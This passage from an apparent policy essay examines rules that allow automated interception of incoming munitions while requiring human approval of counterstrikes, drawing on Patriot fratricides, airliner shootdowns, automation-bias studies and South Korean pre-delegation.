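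This kind of counterstrike would be easy to automate, because the gun is already pointing at the target and the computer only has to fire it. Speed would also help more than it does with artillery. A man who has fired from a window may be gone in five seconds, and a machine gun can hit him in less than one. But there may be a family in the apartment behind the window, and the gun's camera could show them to the crew in a second or two. The split rule lets the computer aim the gun but leaves the shot to the crew, who can at least see the target, though they may have little time to consider it.

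### Weapons that home on radar

Israel's Harpy is a drone that circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal it is programmed to recognize, then dives into the radar and explodes. It has been able to find and attack radars by itself since the early 1990s, and according to Just Security, it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. It can search for more than two hours. The people who launch it need not know of any particular radar, and the one it destroys may have been switched off when the Harpy was launched.

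Attacking a radar can be defensive, because destroying one that is guiding a missile may save the targeted aircraft. In March 1986, after Libya fired missiles at US aircraft over the Gulf of Sidra, American pilots fired radar-homing missiles at the launch site's radar. But an attack on air defenses is also the usual first step in a bombing campaign, so a country that has just lost its radar and can't see whether bombers are coming has good reason to assume they are.

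A radar signal is also weak evidence of hostility. In March 2003, a US F-16 pilot in Iraq fired a radar-homing missile at an American Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. A weapon that reacted to lock-on alone would fire at any friendly radar that locked on to the aircraft.

### Jammers and drone pilots

A jammer can cut a drone's radio link or disrupt its satellite navigation. Jamming counts as interception because it diverts a drone in flight, and it is usually the mildest way to stop one. However, a diverted drone can crash in another country. In August 2025, a drone crashed in a field in southeastern Estonia. Estonian officials thought that Ukraine had launched it at a target in Russia and that Russian jamming had thrown it off course. If they were right, jamming meant to defend Russian territory sent a Ukrainian attack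 drone into a NATO country.

The signals that help a defender find a drone can also reveal its pilot's location. The Chinese drone maker DJI sold a receiver called AeroScope that showed the positions of the company's drones and their pilots. In March 2022, Ukraine's government complained that Russian forces were using it to direct fire. Killing a pilot can stop many future flights, because trained pilots are harder to replace than drones. But a pilot may be in an apartment block, or the signal may come from an antenna some distance from the pilot.

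Vincent describes a surge in unauthorized drones over US bases. Some of the pilots could be spies, but others could be hobbyists in a nearby parking lot, so striking a pilot in the defender's own country could be even less acceptable than striking one abroad.

### Testing a narrower definition

Kallenborn's robot dog example suggests that "defensive" is too flexible a term to base a rule on. On this view, the split rule fails because any army can describe its counterstrikes as defense. Governments faced a similar problem at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, when they tried to ban offensive weapons but couldn't agree which weapons were offensive.

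The alternative is to keep the rule but disregard whether the shooter calls a shot defensive. Automatic fire could be limited to munitions in flight that threaten a defended area. Directive 3000.09 seems to exempt roughly this kind of fire for bases and crewed ships. The table applies the four questions and this narrower definition to the cases above.

| Shot | What it hits | Where | When | What the other side can see | Munition in flight threatening a defended area? |
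|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot fire over Bryansk | Aircraft and crews | Enemy territory | Before they drop their bombs | Lost aircraft, with the shooter unclear | No |
| Boost-phase interception from space | Missile | Space or upper air, over the enemy or a third country | In flight | Orbiting weapons that could also hit satellites | Unclear |
| Strike on missiles in Yemen | Missiles, launchers and perhaps crews | Enemy territory | Before launch | An attack on its soil | No |
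| Drone boat's fire at a helicopter | Aircraft and crew | Sea or enemy territory | Before, during or after an attack on the boat | An armed boat killing a crew | No |
| Trophy's interception of a rocket | Munition | Next to the tank, wherever that is | In flight | A rocket that failed | Yes |
| Tank's fire at the shooter | Person | Usually enemy territory | Afterwards | Return fire | No |
| Harpy's attack on a radar | Radar and perhaps crew | Enemy territory | At any time | Possibly the start of an air campaign | No |
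| Jamming an attack drone | Drone | Own territory, with effects beyond it | In flight | Lost drones and disrupted signals | Yes, if it is heading for the area |
| Strike on a drone pilot | Person | Usually enemy territory | During or after the flight | An attack on a soldier | No |

The definition gives a clear answer in every row except boost-phase interception. The word "defending" is too broad, because the drone boat, the Harpy and the strikes in Yemen could all defend somebody, but none of them hits a munition in flight.

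Both parts of the definition should be more precise. "Threaten" should mean that the system has predicted an impact inside the area or, for a drone or cruise missile, has tracked it on a course towards the area. Otherwise any missile in the air might count as a threat. Under this narrower meaning, a rocket whose engines are still burning would not count, so a person would have to approve a boost-phase interception. Golden Dome's supporters could reasonably object that the extra 30 seconds for approval might lead to the loss of a city. Against the fastest missiles, the defender would have to build more than twice as many interceptors, give up on boost-phase defense, or make an explicit exception for it. An exception might be defensible once a nuclear war has started, when p is no longer close to zero.

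"Defended area" can also be read narrowly or broadly. The definition lets Trophy protect a tank that has invaded another country, because the defended area can be the few meters around the tank. This seems acceptable because destroying a rocket beside the tank doesn't attack anyone else, although fragments can injure people nearby. But if an army declared a whole neighboring province its defended area, it could automatically shoot down munitions that had nothing to do with its own forces. The definition would work better if the area covered only the army's own territory, people and equipment, and those of allies that had agreed to its protection.

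The definition also doesn't cover side effects. Jamming meets the definition even when the jammed drone crashes in Estonia. A commander would still have to limit the jammer's power and direction, just as the land-based Phalanx needs self-destructing shells.

A rule based on the word "defensive" fails in these cases, but a rule that allows automatic interception and requires human control of counterstrikes still works if interception is defined narrowly. The narrow definition weakens defense only moderately, because most of the shots it excludes from automatic fire leave a person some time to decide. The main exceptions are the tank and boost-phase interception.

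### Launchers that can fire both kinds of missile

A country might follow the narrow rule without being able to convince others that it does. The US Aegis Ashore missile defense site at Deveselu, Romania, uses a land-based version of the launcher on US warships. On ships, this launcher fires both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can hit targets more than 1,000 km away. Russia complained for years that the Romanian site could also fire Tomahawks and therefore violated the 1987 treaty banning ground-launched missiles of that range. The United States answered that the site lacked the necessary software and other equipment.

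A little over two weeks after the treaty ended in August 2019, the United States test-fired a Tomahawk from the same type of launcher on land. The test showed that the launcher itself was no obstacle, though it didn't prove that the site in Romania could fire one. Russian planners would have had to trust American statements about software they could not inspect.

Some missiles can be used for both defense and attack. The US Navy designed the SM-6 to shoot down aircraft and missiles, but one sank a retired frigate in a 2016 test. Russia has fired S-300 air defense missiles at Ukrainian cities. An adversary who sees a ship launch an SM-6 during a crisis may have to guess whether it is heading for a drone or for one of their own ships.

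Inspections could help with part of this. In January 2022 the United States offered to let Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the sites in Romania and Poland, in exchange for similar access to two Russian missile bases. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and nothing came of the offer. Inspectors could have looked into the launch tubes, but they would have found it much harder to verify that a person had to approve every counterstrike, because technicians could change the software after the inspectors left.

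The split rule can prevent a country's machines from starting a war, even if nobody else trusts it. It does less to reassure an adversary, who has to plan for what the launcher can do.

### When a shield makes a first strike safer

A missile shield can worry an adversary even if every interceptor works as promised and a person approves every counterstrike. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear missiles with one warhead each, and its rival's shield can stop 40. If the country fires them all, 160 get through, and the shield has made little difference. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 80% of the missiles on the ground, only 40 are left to fire back, and the shield can stop them all. In general, if a first strike destroys a fraction f of N missiles and the shield stops K, then N(1 − f) − K missiles get through, or none if that is negative.

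A shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop retaliation by the weapons that survived a first strike. CBO concluded that the system it priced could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. It called the strategic consequences "unclear" because they depend on how an adversary perceives the shield and responds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The American Physical Society notes that people may see even a limited defense as making a preventive war or preemptive attack easier.

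In the 1983 speech that launched an earlier plan for a national shield, President Reagan acknowledged that defenses paired with offensive weapons could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy". Even an adversary that isn't sure an attack is coming may build more missiles, or prepare to launch them on the first warning, before a strike can destroy them. In the example, doubling its force to 400 missiles would leave it with 80 after a first strike, of which 40 would get through. Launching on warning is cheaper but more dangerous, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

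Supporters of missile defense expect it to make crises calmer. Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that it gives leaders time and options, which is the argument from the Red Sea and Israel on a larger scale. Trump's order also lists a secure second-strike capability among its aims, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Golden Dome* (2025). A defense that protected only a country's missile silos could be reassuring, because it would make a surprise attack on the silos less attractive and still leave the country's cities exposed to retaliation if that country struck first. A shield over the whole country doesn't offer this reassurance.

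Both arguments can be right about different adversaries. A shield that stops a small nuclear power's few missiles may give a president time to think, but it also gives a larger power a reason to keep its missiles ready to launch. Guetlein's emphasis on rogue states might reassure Russia and China about the first stage, though the order also names peer adversaries.

The split rule has no effect on this problem. In the example, a president orders the first strike and the machines only shoot down munitions in flight, so the rival complies with both halves of the rule. Limiting the size of the shield would address the problem more directly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to such limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

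## How the human decision can lose its substance

Under the split rule, an operator may watch an automatic defense and stop a mistaken interception, and a commander must approve every counterstrike. Either person can be present and still have almost no influence on what happens.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a US Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator.

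Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

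The battery sent the coded query that friendly aircraft should answer, but got no reply. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighboring unit's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.

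The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the call. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence.

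Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This arrangement lasted about ten days before it failed too, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

On April 2, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the interceptor searched for the missile, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

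In US Central Command's summary, by contrast, operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the command center then ordered the launch, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each report made the others seem more credible. The two accounts also seem to conflict on discipline. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, but a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if commanders rejected the board's recommendation.

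The accounts contradict each other on whether anyone meant to fire, but the second check failed in both. Either the officer didn't understand what the order would do, or several people confirmed one another's mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the panel was confident that at least eight of the interceptions succeeded. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, which in the earlier model makes p, the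 chance that an alarm is genuine, about 82%, a low figure for a weapon whose mistakes kill aircrews.

The panel recommended giving operators more control, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairing the identification system, which had already performed badly in training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the system earlier. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) blames the Pentagon's process for buying software, which lets soldiers comment only when the contractor has nearly finished.

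After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can grant permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas.

Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army had made the job harder by reducing crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, when the automatic mode seemed to have worked well. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He still considers a high level of automation necessary against saturation attacks.

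A veto is also useless when the machine fails to fire. In 1991, a timing error that grew as the computer ran kept a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Ding writes that specialists knew about the error and had already developed a fix.

An army that allows automatic interception therefore can't rely on the operator to catch the computer's mistakes. It gets more protection from decisions people make beforehand, without time pressure, such as narrowing the classification criteria to the enemy's actual weapons and routing friendly aircraft away from the batteries.

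### Two airliners that people chose to shoot down

Requiring approval for each interception would not necessarily have saved the two aircraft. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire four minutes after it appeared on radar, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

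The ship's Aegis system had correct data showing the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. Bode and Watts describe one possible reason. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. A sailor who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft descending.

The display made this kind of mistake easier. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, wanted it to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. His managers had reasonable objections, such as the lack of space on the screen, and left the indicator out. During a battle, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Ding accepts that the crew made errors but thinks the people who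 designed and bought the system had set them up to fail.

Another American ship, USS Sides, had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane. Human judgment can therefore make a difference, but the captain of the Sides was not in the gunfight. A year earlier, the captain of USS Stark had also held fire on an Iraqi jet, which then killed 37 of his sailors. The Navy loosened its rules of engagement as a result, and the captain of the Vincennes knew what had happened to the Stark.

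Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran on January 8, 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Iranian air defense crews had received several warnings that cruise missiles were coming. One crew fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 176 people on board. According to an Iranian general, the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile, couldn't reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide.

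Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether the launcher was in manual or automatic mode, but they think manual is more likely because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software was unlikely to confuse them. Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. It also said that the operator was required to get approval before firing.

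The approval rule failed when the radio did because the operator could still launch without approval. A lock that opened only when approval arrived would have saved the airliner. It would also have left the crew defenseless against a real cruise missile, which is a serious objection to locking an interceptor. The objection is much weaker for a counterstrike, because keeping a howitzer locked for another ten minutes doesn't let an incoming missile through.

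Friendly aircraft are still at risk. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and on December 4 an American aircraft shot down an F-16, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026). The Pentagon has not said how much of the targeting on December 4 was automatic.

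### Approving what the screen recommends

The commander who approves counterstrikes usually has more time to decide than a Patriot crew, but may not use it because of automation bias. This is the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes two experiments on how readily people defer to a robot's advice about firing on a target. More than 500 participants briefly saw images of possible targets, judged whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion, which was generated at random. When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answer more than half the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

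Holbrook's participants were civilians who knew that nobody would die, so the exact rates may not carry over to officers. If they did, an officer might catch about a third of the false alarms. In the earlier example of a strike on a country at peace, waiting for a human decision was worthwhile if the person caught more than 18% of them, so even this weak check would be better than none. But the participants had formed an opinion before they heard the robot's. An officer who sees the recommendation first has no opinion to defend and may catch fewer false alarms.

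Knowing a little about AI may make the problem worse. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The sample represented the general public, so the study doesn't show how a trained artillery officer would behave, but it suggests that a one-day introduction to the software could make officers less careful.

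Cowen and Williams list long quiet periods, monotony and fatigue among the causes of complacency. They recommend displays that show the evidence behind a recommendation and make the user criticize it or consider alternatives before continuing. The idea is plausible, but they were proposing experiments rather than reporting results.

The best-known wartime example comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers had sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. If Abraham's sources are right, a person approved every strike but rarely checked the target properly.

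Officers may also accept a launch point without question because the screen shows a precise coordinate, even if the radar is 200 meters off or has reported a weapon that doesn't exist. An officer who has only that screen has no basis for deciding whether to approve the counterstrike.

### Orders that settle the answer in advance

Pre-delegation means authorizing subordinates in advance to use force when stated conditions are met. A captain under fire then doesn't have to call the capital for permission. But the people who write the order don't know the circumstances in which subordinates will carry it out.

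South Korea moved in this direction after November 23, 2010, when North Korea fired about 170 shells and rockets at the island of Yeonpyeong and the waters around it, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korean howitzers began shooting back about 13 minutes later and fired 80 shells. Many South Koreans considered this response too slow and weak, and the defense minister resigned. The new minister, Kim Kwan-jin, told frontline troops to stop asking whether to shoot, and to act first and report afterwards. He also said the military would strike the forces supporting and commanding an attack, as well as the guns that carried it out. In 2013 President Park Geun-hye called for a strong initial response to any provocation "without any political considerations."

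A captain who fires under such orders satisfies the wording of the split rule, because a human has authorized the counterstrike. But the captain decides only whether an attack has taken place. The minister decided months or years earlier whether it would be wise to answer one, and perhaps to shell a headquarters as well. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary in 2010, recalled in his memoir *Duty* that South Korea's original plans for retaliating over Yeonpyeong were disproportionately aggressive, and that American officials spent days on the telephone trying to prevent escalation. A captain under orders to act first would fire before officials could make such calls.

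The orders were tested on August 20, 2015, after land mines had maimed two South Korean soldiers and the South had resumed propaganda broadcasts across the border. According to South Korea, the North fired one anti-aircraft round shortly before 4 p.m. and several larger shells about 20 minutes later. The South fired back with 29 artillery shells at 5:04 p.m., more than an hour after the first shot. South Korean press reports attributed part of the delay to staff checking whether the first radar track was false. The South aimed at an area just north of the border line instead of at the North Korean guns, and neither side reported casualties. North Korea denied firing at all. Five days later, the two governments ended the crisis with an agreement.

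The officers had permission to shoot at once, yet they checked the track and chose a target where they were unlikely to kill anyone. An automatic howitzer would have shelled the calculated launch point within minutes. This is fairly good evidence that pre-delegation doesn't have to remove human judgment. But nobody had died in the shelling, and a commander facing casualties might have followed the order more literally.

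People may return fire even when they have had time to suspect an accident. In May 2020, North Korean machine-gun bullets hit a South Korean guard post. South Korea's military thought the North might have fired by accident, but it still returned fire about half an hour later. The US-led UN Command could not establish whether the North's shots were deliberate and concluded that both sides had violated the armistice.

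### When delay looks like the greater danger

An official who delays a counterstrike may have to explain why the enemy's guns fired again and killed more soldiers, but usually gets no credit for preventing a mistaken one, because the war it might have started never happens. South Korea's defense minister lost his job over a response that people thought too timid. Commanders who see this learn that holding back too long is worse for their careers than approving a mistaken strike.

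Institutions tend to correct the last mistake. The attack on the Stark led the Navy to loosen its rules before the Vincennes incident, and the Patriot shootdowns led the Air Force to tighten control so much that it could have blocked a necessary interception. After Yeonpyeong, South Korea set out to respond faster.

Paperwork can also make officers more likely to approve strikes. If an army extended the Pentagon's "risk of inaction" records from counter-drone equipment to counterstrikes, an officer would need to justify every refusal in writing but could approve a strike with one click. At the end of a 12-hour shift, that difference could decide a doubtful case. Recording the reasons for approvals as well would remove the difference, but it would take a minute or two per strike.

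### Whether targeting software is itself a weapon

The Pentagon could also try to protect the human decision by changing what it calls a weapon. In a 2026 proposal for CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that targeting software should count as an autonomous weapon because it makes the decision to strike. They want to stop such software from escaping the rules on testing and accountability.

For example, an army might buy a howitzer that needs no senior review because it fires only at targets an officer has selected. Another office might buy software that ranks launch points and call it a planning tool. If a later update let the software send the top-ranked launch point straight to the howitzer, the army would have an automatic counterstrike weapon, although neither office had set out to buy one.

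The existing definitions already seem to cover this example, which supports the view in Just Security's article on them that they suffice. The test in Directive 3000.09 is whether a *system* selects and engages targets by itself. The radar, software and howitzer together do so, whichever computer makes the choice. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms also counts the equipment a weapon needs as part of a weapon system, and Bondar and Mande themselves call the current definition functional rather than physical.

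Still, a sentence saying so would be easy to add and would make it harder for the second office to overlook the question. The broader part of the proposal is harder to defend. It would cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include software that plans a drone's route or clears the airspace for artillery. Three senior officials couldn't examine all of that carefully, and might start approving it as a formality themselves.

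Neither definition deals with software that recommends a target and waits for approval. As long as an officer has to approve each target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, even if the officer has approved the last 500 recommendations without opening a map. Someone has to look at how the officer works to find out whether each approval reflects a real decision.

### What a real approval would need

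Bode and Watts draw three conditions for meaningful control from air defense. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. The conditions can be stricter for a commander who approves counterstrikes, because the commander has more time than an air defense crew and makes a more political decision.

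The commander needs information that does not come from the system making the recommendation. As with the alliance that votes on retaliation, a second opinion adds little if it relies on the same radar track. The batteries that confirmed each other's reports in 2003 may have had this problem. The commander could check a launch point independently by looking through a drone's camera, asking a soldier who can see the site or telephoning the neighboring army.

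The commander also needs the authority to refuse, even when the conditions in a standing order are met. Otherwise the decision was made when the order was written, and the commander merely reports that an attack has happened. Silence has to count as a refusal, as the split rule requires. Pre-delegation can meet these requirements if the order permits a captain to return fire without requiring it, and reserves strikes on headquarters or across a border for someone more senior.

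The time available for each decision depends on the number of requests as well as the speed of the attack. If 40 requests arrive in an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, one officer can check 12 of them. Under a five-second minimum like the one Congress could impose, the same officer could approve 720 in an hour. The army can add officers or let the unchecked requests expire. Letting them expire in a large war would allow some enemy guns to escape and fire again, so adding officers is better if the army has them.

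An army can test whether its approvals have any substance by mixing false requests into an exercise without telling the officers. If they refuse only 3 out of 20, they are catching 15%, less than the 18% that made waiting worthwhile in the earlier example. An automatic gun would have fired on all 20, so finding out why the officers approved the other 17 is a better response than letting the gun fire by itself.
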